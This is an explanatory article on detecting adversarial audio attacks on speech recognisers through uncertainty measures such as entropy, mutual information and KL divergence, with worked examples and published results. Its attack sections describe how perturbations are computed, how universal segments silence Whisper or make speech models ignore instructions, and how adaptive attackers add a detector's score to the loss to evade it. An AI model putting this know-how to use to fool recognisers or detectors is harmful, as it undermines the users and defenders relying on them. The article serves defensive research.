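# Uncertainty estimates for detecting adversarial attacks on speech recognition

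## How speech recognisers are attacked and how a detector is scored

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Phones, smart speakers and call centres rely on it, and in many products the text triggers an action, such as making a purchase or unlocking a door. Since 2018 researchers have known how to make a recogniser output a sentence of their choice instead of the words spoken. They compute a quiet noise and add it to a recording, in which a human listener still hears the original words. The altered recording is called an adversarial example. A recording that has not been altered in this way is called benign, even if it contains a lot of traffic noise.

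One kind of defence leaves the recogniser unchanged and tries to detect attacked recordings. Recognisers compute probabilities before they output words. A detector can check how evenly those probabilities are spread over the possible outputs, or how much the output varies when the defender samples the model several times. Both measure uncertainty. Whether they separate attacked recordings from benign ones depends on the recogniser and the attack.

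### From sound to text

A recording reaches the recogniser as a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second. The recogniser cuts the list into short overlapping frames and describes each frame by the strength of the frequencies in it. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common method as a Fourier transform, followed by a filter that mimics the frequency response of the human ear, a logarithm (because people perceive loudness logarithmically) and a cosine transform.

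A neural network then uses the frames to assign a probability, at each time step, to every unit in its output vocabulary. These probabilities sum to 1 and form the token distribution. With a vocabulary of three letters, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) would be a confident step and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) an uncertain one. A decoding procedure picks the text that best fits the whole series of distributions.

In a hybrid recogniser, the output units are the states of a hidden Markov model. This model treats speech as a chain of hidden states (roughly, pieces of speech sounds), with a probability for each move from one state to the next. The network scores the states frame by frame, and the search for the most likely words combines those scores with the Markov model, a pronunciation dictionary and a language model. Kaldi is the best-known toolkit of this type. *Imperio* (2019), a paper on adversarial examples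 that still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room, attacked Kaldi and named Amazon's Alexa among the systems that used it.

End-to-end recognisers replace this chain of parts with one network that outputs characters or pieces of words. The simplest variant uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method for cases where nobody has marked which moment of the audio belongs to which letter. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, give a compact account of it. The network outputs one distribution per frame, 50 per second in their case, over the letters, the space and a special blank, written ε. To read off a text, the decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so that "a a b ε ε b" becomes "abb". Many frame-by-frame sequences collapse to the same phrase $p$, and the probability of the phrase is the sum over all of them:

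$$\Pr(p \mid y) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p,y)} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of sequence $\pi$'s symbol at frame $i$. Searching all phrases would take far too long, so greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in every frame, while beam search keeps several candidate sequences and chooses among them at the end.

Other end-to-end systems have an encoder, which processes the recording, and a decoder, which outputs one token at a time. The decoder, which may be a recurrent network or a transformer, uses an attention mechanism to weight the parts of the audio that matter for each token. A time step in these systems is one output token rather than a slice of audio. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) describes one such system, OpenAI's Whisper, which converts the audio into a map of frequencies over time, in chunks of 30 seconds. Its decoder then generates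 tokens until it outputs a marker that ends the transcript. Speech language models also include a general-purpose language model. Qwen2-Audio, for example, passes the output of a Whisper encoder to a language model with seven billion parameters, which can then transcribe, translate or answer questions.

Vocabulary size varies widely between recognisers. The seven used in *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) had output layers ranging from 32 units, for a German system that outputs characters, to 21,128, for a Mandarin one. Probability can be spread much more widely over 21,128 units than over 32, so the cut-off for "too uncertain" has to be set for each recogniser.

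### What an attacker computes

Let $f$ be the recogniser, $x$ a recording and $y = f(x)$ its correct transcript. In the definition that Pizarro and colleagues use, a targeted adversarial example is a recording $x + \delta$, with a small perturbation $\delta$, for which

$$f(x+\delta) = \hat{y} \neq y,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is a transcript of the attacker's choosing. An untargeted attack needs only $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. To find $\delta$ for a targeted attack, the attacker usually minimises a sum of two losses by gradient descent:

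$$\min_{\delta} \; \left( L_{\text{text}} + c \, L_{\text{noise}} \right)$$

The first term falls as the output approaches the target text, and the second falls as the noise becomes quieter or harder to hear. The weight $c$ starts small so that the search first finds any perturbation that works. The weight often grows after that, and the search then reduces the noise.

Attackers differ in what they know about the recogniser and the detector. A white-box attacker has the recogniser's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks this access. Some black-box attackers can send in audio and read the output, which may include probabilities or just the text. Others cannot query the target, so they compute the attack on a surrogate, a public model that they hope resembles it. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and optimises the perturbation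 to pass it. An attack can be white-box with respect to the recogniser without being adaptive.

### Five attacks that recur in the experiments

The Carlini-Wagner attack is targeted and white-box. Carlini and Wagner tested it on Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser, using 100 recordings with ten wrong target phrases each. Every attempt succeeded, meaning that the output matched the target letter for letter. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, so its peak amplitude was about one thirty-fifth of the recording's. After finding a perturbation that works, the attack lowers the permitted loudness and searches again, repeating this until it finds none that works. The result is therefore close to the smallest perturbation the method can find. In 2018 this took about an hour per recording on one consumer graphics card.

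The psychoacoustic attack, also targeted and white-box, starts from a Carlini-Wagner example and reshapes the noise to make it harder for people to hear. A loud tone masks quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time, so the attacker computes a masking threshold for each frequency and moves the noise below it. Schönherr and colleagues developed the idea in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues reported that the attack succeeded on every full-sentence target, and a listening study supported their claim that the noise was effectively imperceptible. The noise need not contain less energy, because the method changes only how a listener perceives a given amount of noise, as *Sequential Randomized Smoothing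 for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) points out.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box attack that comes from research on images. The speech experiments mostly use it untargeted. The attacker fixes a noise budget, repeatedly steps in the direction that makes the correct transcript less likely, and scales the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead fixes the goal and minimises the noise needed to reach it. In the main experiments of Pizarro and colleagues, the PGD budget was 25 decibels, which caps the perturbation's overall amplitude at about one eighteenth of the recording's.

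The genetic attack needs no gradients, but it does need the model's output probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, designed it as a targeted black-box attack on a model that recognises single command words such as "yes" and "stop". The attacker makes many copies of the recording, with random noise in the least significant bits of some samples, and runs the model on each copy to get the probability of the target word. The attacker then mixes samples from the copies that score highest, adds a few random changes and repeats. This reached the target in 87% of cases within 500 rounds. Pizarro and colleagues used an untargeted version on full sentences, a different and harder setting than a ten-word vocabulary.

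The Kenansville attack is named after a town in Florida, whose name a recogniser produced when it misheard the words "no evil". It is untargeted and black-box, and Abdullah and colleagues needed fewer than 15 queries to the target per recording. The attacker splits the recording into components, such as its frequencies, deletes the weakest ones, checks the new transcript and adjusts the threshold. Abdullah and colleagues hypothesised that recognisers rely on parts of the signal that people do not need to understand speech. The procedure does not compute gradients or steer the output probabilities, so Kenansville resembles ordinary signal degradation more closely than the other four attacks do. Its effect depends heavily on the threshold. When Pizarro and colleagues deleted weak frequencies holding up to a tenth of the signal's power, between 41% and 74% of the words came out wrong. With a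 limit of about 0.3% of the power, between 4% and 21% did, which is not far from the recognisers' ordinary error rates.

### Attacks on current systems

These five methods date from 2019 or earlier, and most of the recognisers they first fooled are out of use, but newer models are also vulnerable. In 2024 Raina and colleagues trained a universal noise segment, 0.64 seconds long, that an attacker can put in front of any recording to make Whisper output nothing. The attacker needs white-box access once, to train the segment, and no computation after that. Wong and Shen repeated the attack on two small English versions of Whisper and got empty transcripts for 93% and 94% of recordings. A segment trained on one version never silenced the other, so a segment that works across recordings does not necessarily work across models.

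Larger systems need longer adversarial segments. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 0.64-second segment did nothing to silence Qwen2-Audio, while a 3.2-second segment silenced it on practically every recording. IBM's Granite-Speech went silent on 98.5% of recordings with greedy decoding but on only 46% with beam search. Ma, Qian and colleagues also trained segments that made the model ignore its instructions and do another task, and segments meant to silence it only for speakers of one gender or one language.

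The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) converts a recording into the internal features of a speech model, perturbs those features, and synthesises new audio from the result, rather than adding noise to the sound directly. It is untargeted and uses Whisper-small as its surrogate. On English speech, it caused 75% wrong words on an undefended Whisper-small, slightly fewer than some older attacks. Adversarial training (training on attacked recordings) reduced the wrong words caused by PGD from 61% to below 10%, but the feature attack still caused 67% to 71%. The same audio also caused 53% wrong words on Whisper-large and around 40% on two CTC recognisers, although the attacker had not used any of these three models.

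*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on live speech, where the attacker cannot know what the speaker will say next. The system uses a language model to predict the continuation from the first few seconds of speech, then generates noise to fit the prediction. With noise 20 decibels below the speech, the share of words that a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser got wrong rose from 2% to almost 36%, about three times what the best earlier live attack achieved. Generating three seconds of noise took 0.6 seconds on average.

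The silencing segments and the feature attack do not quite fit the formula $x + \delta$, because the first lengthens the recording and the second rebuilds it. Most published uncertainty detectors were tested only on the five older attacks, and good results on those may not hold for the new ones.

### Scoring the attack

The usual measure of what an attack does to a transcript is the word error rate. It compares the output with a reference text of $N$ words and counts the words that someone would have to substitute ($S$), delete ($D$) or insert ($I$):

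$$\text{WER} = 100 \cdot \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The word error rate depends on which text is used as the reference. Suppose the speaker says "turn the lights on", the attacker wants "turn the alarm off", and the recogniser outputs the attacker's text exactly. The error rate is 50% against the original and zero against the attacker's text. A targeted attack succeeds when the error rate against the attacker's text is low, and an untargeted attack succeeds when the error rate against the original is high. The rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser may insert more words than the reference contains.

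For the loudness of the perturbation, most of the detection papers report a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Every 10 decibels stand for a factor of ten in energy, so at 20 decibels the speech carries a hundred times the energy of the noise. The segmental version computes the ratio separately for each of $M$ short segments and averages the results. If $X_m$ is the energy of the clean recording in segment $m$ (the sum of its squared samples) and $\Delta_m$ the energy of the perturbation there, then

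$$\text{segmental SNR} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} 10 \log_{10} \frac{X_m}{\Delta_m}.$$

A lower value means a louder perturbation, and a negative value means the perturbation has, on average, more energy than the speech. Pizarro and colleagues ran all five attacks on their seven recognisers, which allows a rare direct comparison. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the recognisers' averages.

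| Attack | Goal | Access to the recogniser | Word error rate | Segmental SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | targeted | white-box | 0–1.2% against the attacker's text | 14.9 to 31.9 |
| Psychoacoustic | targeted | white-box | 0–1.2% against the attacker's text | 15.1 to 29.5 |
| PGD | untargeted | white-box | 90–126% against the original | 6.9 to 20.1 |
| Genetic | untargeted | black-box, with output probabilities | 18–44% against the original | 1.7 to 8.8 |
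| Kenansville | untargeted | black-box | 41–74% against the original | −6.1 to 6.2 |

The two targeted attacks add the least noise and make the recognisers output nearly every word the attacker chose. Their segmental ratios hardly differ, although only one of them hides its noise from listeners, so the ratio is a poor measure of what people notice. It can also disagree with other measures of loudness. The genetic attack is quieter than PGD on most of the seven recognisers by Carlini and Wagner's peak measure, but louder on all of them by the segmental ratio. This is probably because the ratio counts every segment equally, including pauses, where even faint noise outweighs the signal.

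### Scoring the detector

A detector gives each recording a score and flags the recording if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked recordings that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign recordings that it flags. For example, if three benign recordings score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three attacked ones score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.65 flags two of the three attacked recordings and no benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 flags all three attacked recordings but also flags one benign recording.

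To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the example, the attacked recording scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

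A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice, because the area covers all thresholds, including those with a false positive rate of 30%, which nobody would accept in a product. Even at a rate of 1%, a voice assistant that handles 10,000 benign commands a day would reject 100 of them, and few owners would tolerate more. Pizarro and colleagues therefore also report accuracy at a threshold that aims for at most 1% false positives and at least 50% true positives. They tested on 100 benign recordings at a time, so a single false positive changes the rate by a full percentage point, and results at such low rates are coarse.

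### The uncertainty hypothesis

Uncertainty detectors rest on the hypothesis that a model is less certain about an attacked input than a benign one. Pizarro and colleagues call this an intuition, and there is a decent argument for it. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works. The speaker's real words are still in the recording, and the perturbation only has to make the target text more probable than them. If the search stops as soon as this happens, the true token should be almost as probable as the target token at many time steps, and the token distribution should be flatter than usual.

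Whether the search stops there depends on the attacker's loss function, as Carlini and Wagner's paper shows. Their basic attack minimises the CTC loss. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", this loss still falls as the "A" becomes more A-like, although only the last letter needs to change. Minimising it therefore also tends to make the recogniser's output more confident. Carlini and Wagner also tried a second loss that ignores a letter once it scores higher than all others. With this loss the average noise was 38 decibels below the speech instead of 31, but the results were reliable only with greedy decoding. Under beam search the text often resembled the target without matching it, as one would expect if many letters were only just ahead. By this reasoning the second loss should leave more uncertainty than the first, and a detector that works against one may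 not work against the other.

The argument for detecting attacks through uncertainty is weaker when the attack is untargeted. PGD lowers the probability of the correct transcript without controlling where that probability goes, so the result may be a flat distribution or a confident mistake. The silencing attacks on Whisper look even harder to detect, because they are trained to maximise the probability that the first token is the end marker. When they succeed, the detector has only one token distribution to examine, and the attacker has optimised it for low uncertainty. An adaptive attacker can also add the detector's score to the loss.

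Many benign recordings are hard to transcribe. When Pizarro and colleagues added background noise to benign English speech, the word error rate of their transformer recogniser rose from 3.1% to 11.9%. A model that makes nearly four times as many mistakes is probably also less certain, so a detector tuned on clean audiobooks could mistake a recording from a bad microphone for an attack. The test therefore needs noisy benign recordings as well as clean ones.

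## Entropy, mutual information, variance and divergence, with a worked example

A detector can measure how flat a recogniser's token distributions are, or how much several outputs drawn for the same audio differ. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) used both approaches on a recogniser of spoken digits. It measured flatness with entropy, and disagreement between outputs with mutual information, variance and averaged KL divergence. These measures respond to different things, so an attack that is obvious under one may not show up under another.

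### How to get several draws

An ordinary neural network has one set of weights, fixed at the end of training. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights. Its designer starts from a prior, a broad distribution chosen before training. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn the prior into a posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, which favours weights $\theta$ that are plausible under the prior and also predict the data well. To process a recording $x$, the network averages its predictions over the posterior:

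$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \theta_t)$$

Nobody can compute this integral, or the posterior itself, for a network of useful size. Developers therefore fit a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$ from which they can sample. They choose the $q$ that maximises the evidence lower bound,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\right] - \text{KL}\left[q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\right].$$

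The first term is higher when the weights predict the training data better. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to penalise a $q$ that is far from the prior $p(\theta)$. Maximising the whole expression brings $q$ as close to the true posterior as its simpler form allows. Each set of weights $\theta_t$ sampled from $q$ then gives one draw.

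Monte Carlo dropout needs much less work. Developers train many networks with dropout, which sets the outputs of a random subset of neurons to zero at each training step so that the network does not rely on a few of them. They normally switch dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, so each pass of the same recording runs through a different sub-network. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that these passes approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior.

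The dropout approximation is crude. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compressed images of handwritten digits into two dimensions and mapped a dropout network's uncertainty over the resulting plane. They found holes, which are regions far from any training image where the network confidently assigned a digit to a meaningless picture. They attribute these holes to dropout exploring only weights near one good solution, although very different weights may fit the data equally well. Some of the holes closed when they pooled the draws of several dropout networks, each trained from different starting weights.

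A deep ensemble relies on those different starting weights alone. The developer trains several networks on the same data, and each network supplies one draw. The ensemble has no explicit posterior, although researchers often treat its members as samples from one. An ensemble of five requires five training runs and five times the memory, whereas dropout needs only extra passes at test time, though it may need many. Däubener and colleagues took five draws from their ensemble and five from their Bayesian network, but 100 from their dropout network, because it recognised speech less accurately with five. An ensemble also gives the same recording the same score on every run, whereas scores from dropout or sampled weights vary unless the defender fixes the random numbers.

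The draws must refer to the same position in the text. This is automatic in a hybrid or CTC recogniser, because each time step is a slice of audio. A decoder with attention predicts each token from the tokens before it, so if one draw has produced "turn the" and another "turned her", their next distributions are not comparable. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, average the members' distributions at every step, choose the next token from the average and give all members the same text to continue. This also improved recognition. On clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, a single transformer recogniser got 5.6% of the words wrong, and an ensemble of six combined this way got 4.2%. Averaging the members' probabilities for whole sentences gave 4.5%.

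### The formulas

Let $p_t(c)$ be the probability that draw $t$ gives to output unit $c$ at one time step, with $K$ units and $T$ draws, and let $\bar{p}(c)$ be the average over the draws. Predictive entropy is

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar{p}(c) \ln \bar{p}(c).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one output unit has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ units are equally likely. That maximum is 1.10 nats for three units, 4.55 for the 95 states of the digit recogniser and 9.96 for a vocabulary of 21,128. Entropy needs no sampling, since with a single network $\bar{p}$ is that network's output. It is high whenever the distribution is flat, whatever the reason, and it cannot detect attacks that leave the recogniser confident.

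Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single draws:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Mutual information, $I$, is zero if all draws are identical, however flat they are, and grows as they differ more. It is the amount someone would expect to learn about the weights from being told the correct output. If all plausible weights predict the same thing, knowing that output does not help to choose between them. Mutual information cannot exceed the predictive entropy, because the subtracted term is never negative. It also cannot exceed $\ln T$, which is 0.69 nats for two draws and 1.61 for five.

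Predictive variance measures how much each unit's probability varies across the draws. Summed over the units, it is

$$V = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(c)^2 - \bar{p}(c)^2 \right).$$

Däubener and colleagues give the formula for a single unit, Smith and Gal average over the units, and *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the sum. For a given recogniser, the sum and the average differ only by the constant factor $K$, so a detector ranks recordings in the same order with either.

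Averaged KL divergence compares each draw with the next:

$$A = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_t(c) \ln \frac{p_t(c)}{p_{t+1}(c)}$$

The published formula omits the sum over units, but a divergence between two distributions requires it. Däubener and colleagues introduced this measure for their detector. The order of the draws affects the result, although they argued that it needs no attention because the draws are independent. Suppose two of three draws are identical and the third differs from them by a divergence of 2.457 nats in either direction. If the different draw comes last, only one of the two comparisons involves it and the average is 1.228. If it comes in the middle, both comparisons involve it and the average is 2.457. With 100 draws this hardly matters, but with five it adds noise to the score. In an ensemble the order stays the same for every recording, which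 removes the randomness, but the choice of pairs is still arbitrary.

KL divergence also has no upper limit. A unit with a probability of 0.05 in one draw and one in a billion in the next adds almost 0.9 nats, although neither draw would output it. Mutual information limits such effects because it compares each draw with an average that includes that draw.

### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

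Smith and Gal distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, the best prediction for a fair coin is fifty-fifty however many tosses the model was trained on, and any listener might hear a swallowed syllable between two words as "in" or "and". Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, when the training data did not determine its weights well enough for a kind of input, such as speech in an accent missing from the training set. More training data would reduce it. Malinin and Gales call the two data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty.

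Rearranging the formula for mutual information separates them:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{in the data}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{in the model}}$$

If the syllable is ambiguous, every plausible set of weights should give a similar flat distribution, and all the entropy falls in the first term. If the weights are poorly determined, different sets should give different answers, and the second term, the mutual information, grows. This separation depends on how well the sampled weights represent the plausible ones. In the holes that Smith and Gal found, a dropout network's samples agree when they should differ, so the mutual information is low even for an input that resembles nothing in the training set.

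The distinction matters for attack detection because ambiguous speech is common and harmless. Smith and Gal hypothesize that adversarial images lie away from the natural images the model was trained on, in regions where nothing constrains its predictions. Both entropy and mutual information should rise there. Entropy should also rise on natural but ambiguous inputs, where mutual information should not, so a detector based on entropy would raise false alarms.

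### One time step with three classes

Three cases show how the measures differ. Each has two draws over three output units, such as the letters "a", "b" and "c".

| Case | Draws | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance | KL divergence between the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sound | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) twice | 0.112 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous sound | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) twice | 0.943 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
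| Conflicting draws | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | 0.857 | 0.463 | 0.361 | 2.457 |

For the ambiguous sound, the average equals each draw, and the entropy is

$$-0.5 \ln 0.5 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 = 0.943$$

The draws are identical, so each has the same entropy as their average and mutual information is zero. Variance and KL divergence are also zero.

The conflicting draws average to (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.857. Each draw on its own is fairly confident and has an entropy of 0.394, which leaves 0.857 − 0.394 = 0.463 for mutual information. The probability of "a" lies 0.425 above the average in one draw and 0.425 below it in the other, which gives a variance of 0.425² = 0.181. The letter "b" adds the same amount and "c" adds nothing, for a total of 0.361. The KL divergence from one draw to the other is

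$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.9} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.05} = 0.85 \ln 18 = 2.457.$$

The ambiguous sound has the highest entropy of the three cases, so a threshold low enough to flag the conflicting draws would flag it too. Every disagreement measure is zero for the ambiguous sound and positive for the conflicting draws, so any of them separates the two cases. If attacks mainly cause conflict between draws, the extra computation needed for sampling is worthwhile.

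All four measures can miss an attack that makes the model confident in the wrong output. Suppose the speaker said "a", but an attacker's perturbation makes both draws output (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). Every score is then the same as for the clear benign recording. Smith and Gal point out that an attacker partly works towards this result anyway, because raising the target's probability takes probability away from all other classes and so tends to lower the entropy. Entropy is an upper bound on mutual information, so a very low entropy forces mutual information down as well. An attacker who makes the averaged output confident enough therefore does not have to reduce the disagreement between draws separately.

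### Why variance is a rough substitute for mutual information

Researchers used variance before anyone had justified it. Smith and Gal showed that it is the first term in a series expansion of mutual information. If $\ln p$ is replaced by its approximation $p - 1$, the entropy of a distribution becomes $1 - \sum_c p(c)^2$. Putting this into the formula for mutual information gives

$$I \approx \left(1 - \sum_{c} \bar{p}(c)^2\right) - \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{c} p_t(c)^2\right) = V.$$

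The approximation is good for probabilities close to 1 and poor for small ones. At $p = 0.01$, $p - 1$ is −0.99 while the logarithm is −4.61. Variance therefore gives little weight to disagreement about unlikely units. For example, the draws (0.98, 0.019, 0.001) and (0.98, 0.001, 0.019) agree on the most likely unit but disagree about the second most likely. Their mutual information is about 0.0099 and their variance is 0.00016, roughly sixty times smaller. For the conflicting draws in the table, mutual information was only 1.3 times the variance. In a recogniser with thousands of output units, most of them unlikely at any given moment, variance discards a lot of information about how the draws differ.

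A practical advantage of variance is that it contains no logarithms. The detector in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* has to minimise its uncertainty measure over a set of parameters, and it uses variance instead of mutual information because minimising mutual information is a highly non-convex problem.

### Comparing every draw with every other

Averaged KL divergence uses only neighbouring draws. Comparing all ordered pairs, including each draw with itself, gives the expected pairwise KL divergence

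$$P = \frac{1}{T^2} \sum_{s=1}^{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(p_s \,\|\, p_t).$$

Malinin and Gales showed that this quantity is the sum of mutual information and a measure that they introduced, reverse mutual information. Mutual information equals the average divergence from each draw to the mean, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \text{KL}(p_t \| \bar{p})$. Reverse mutual information swaps the two arguments:

$$R = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(\bar{p} \,\|\, p_t), \qquad P = I + R$$

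The proof takes a few lines. Writing out the logarithms and averaging over both draws gives

$$P = \underbrace{-\sum_{c} \bar{p}(c)\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \ln p_t(c)}_{C} \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t),$$

where $C$ is the average cross-entropy between the draws. Subtracting and adding $H(\bar{p})$ splits this into $C - H(\bar{p})$, which is $R$, and $H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$, which is $I$. Since no KL divergence is negative, the pairwise measure is never smaller than mutual information.

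The conflicting draws can serve as a check. There are four ordered pairs. The two self-pairs contribute nothing and the other two contribute 2.457 each, so $P$ = 4.914 / 4 = 1.228. The divergence from the average to either draw is

$$0.475 \ln \frac{0.475}{0.9} + 0.475 \ln \frac{0.475}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.05} = 0.766,$$

and 0.463 + 0.766 gives 1.228 again, up to rounding. Averaged KL divergence is twice as large in this example because it leaves out the self-pairs. With five draws, the self-pairs lower the average by only a fifth.

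Researchers dispute whether mutual information or $P$ better represents uncertainty in the model. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that mutual information treats the average as if it were the true distribution. In the example, the average is split evenly between "a" and "b", a prediction that neither draw makes. They argue that if one of the draws is right and nobody knows which, the relevant quantity is $P$, the expected mismatch between one draw and another. Malinin and Gales had written that only mutual information separates cleanly into total and data uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues call this an error, since $P$ also separates this way if the total is the cross-entropy $C$. In the example, $C$ is 1.623, of which 0.394 is data uncertainty and 1.228 is model uncertainty.

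They also compared the two measures on photographs, testing how well each detected images of unknown objects and natural images that classifiers tend to get wrong. The pairwise measure had the higher AUROC in seven of eight comparisons. With Monte Carlo dropout on the commonly misclassified images, it scored 0.860 and mutual information 0.829. The exception was a full deep ensemble on the same images, where mutual information scored 0.890 and the pairwise measure 0.880. None of the photographs had been attacked, so the results support the pairwise measure for unusual inputs in general but provide little evidence about computed perturbations.

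### How much the choice matters for speech

Malinin and Gales tested the measures on speech, again without attacks. They trained their six transformer recognisers on LibriSpeech and checked how well each measure separated clean LibriSpeech recordings from three kinds of unfamiliar input. The values in the table are AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar input | Entropy | Mutual information | Pairwise KL | Reverse mutual information | Variance of the sentence's probability |
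|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier, harder audiobooks | 0.767 | 0.764 | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.720 |
| English meetings | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.873 |
| French | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

Four of the measures perform practically equally well. Malinin and Gales explain that speech usually has one correct transcript, so the data contribute little uncertainty, and recognisers that are very confident on familiar audio become less confident when conditions change. Plain entropy then works as well as the measures that require an ensemble.

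Variance performs worse than the other measures. It is defined slightly differently here, as the variance across the ensemble of the whole output sentence's probability, adjusted for length. When Malinin and Gales used the variance of the logarithm of that probability instead, the values for meetings and French rose to 0.958 and 0.980. This is consistent with the explanation above that variance on the raw scale gives little weight to differences between small probabilities.

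In the same paper, entropy failed badly when an ensemble trained to translate English into German was given French sentences. The ensemble copied much of the French into its output with great confidence. Entropy was lower than on proper English and had an AUROC of 0.26, compared with 0.63 for mutual information and 0.72 for reverse mutual information. A successful attack on a recogniser could resemble this case more than the speech results, because the attacker wants a confident wrong answer.

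In the table, the scores also separate benign French speech from benign English almost perfectly, so a detector built on them would probably treat a French speaker as an attacker. Ordinary recognition errors can cause similar false alarms. On the harder audiobooks, entropy was the best of the sampled measures at locating wrong tokens, slightly ahead of mutual information. This sensitivity is useful for finding mistakes but is a drawback in an attack detector, which should ignore them.

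### Origins in image classification

Researchers first used sampled networks to detect attacks on images. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran every image through a dropout network 50 times, computed the variance of each class probability and averaged the variances over the classes. They tested several attacks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They also included benign images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes, to make sure that the detector responded to attacks rather than to any disturbance.

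Variance usually rose under attack. With Carlini and Wagner's image attack, it was higher than for the original in 98.5% of the digits and 92.9% of the photographs. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of an iterative gradient attack closely related to PGD. The version that stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake raised variance for 83.4% of the photographs and 99.2% of the digits. The version that kept going for a fixed number of steps, well past the first mistake, raised it for only 4.0% of the photographs and 60.7% of the digits. The extra steps had pushed almost all the photographs into regions where the network was more certain than it had been about the originals.

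An attack can thus push an input past the uncertain region even if the attacker knows nothing about the detector. Feinman and colleagues added a second feature for this case, an estimate of how close the image's internal representation lies to those of training images from the predicted class. Under the longer version of the attack, that estimate fell for 98.8% of the photographs. Their final detector combined both features and reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93 on three image collections, but they trained it on examples of the same attacks they tested it on.

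Smith and Gal asked which measure such a detector should use. In one experiment, they blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produced a double exposure that no one would write. Blending inside an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) produced a plausible digit, such as one halfway between a 1 and a 7. Entropy was high for both kinds of image, but mutual information was high for the double exposures and low for the plausible digits, as the hypothesis about natural but ambiguous inputs predicts.

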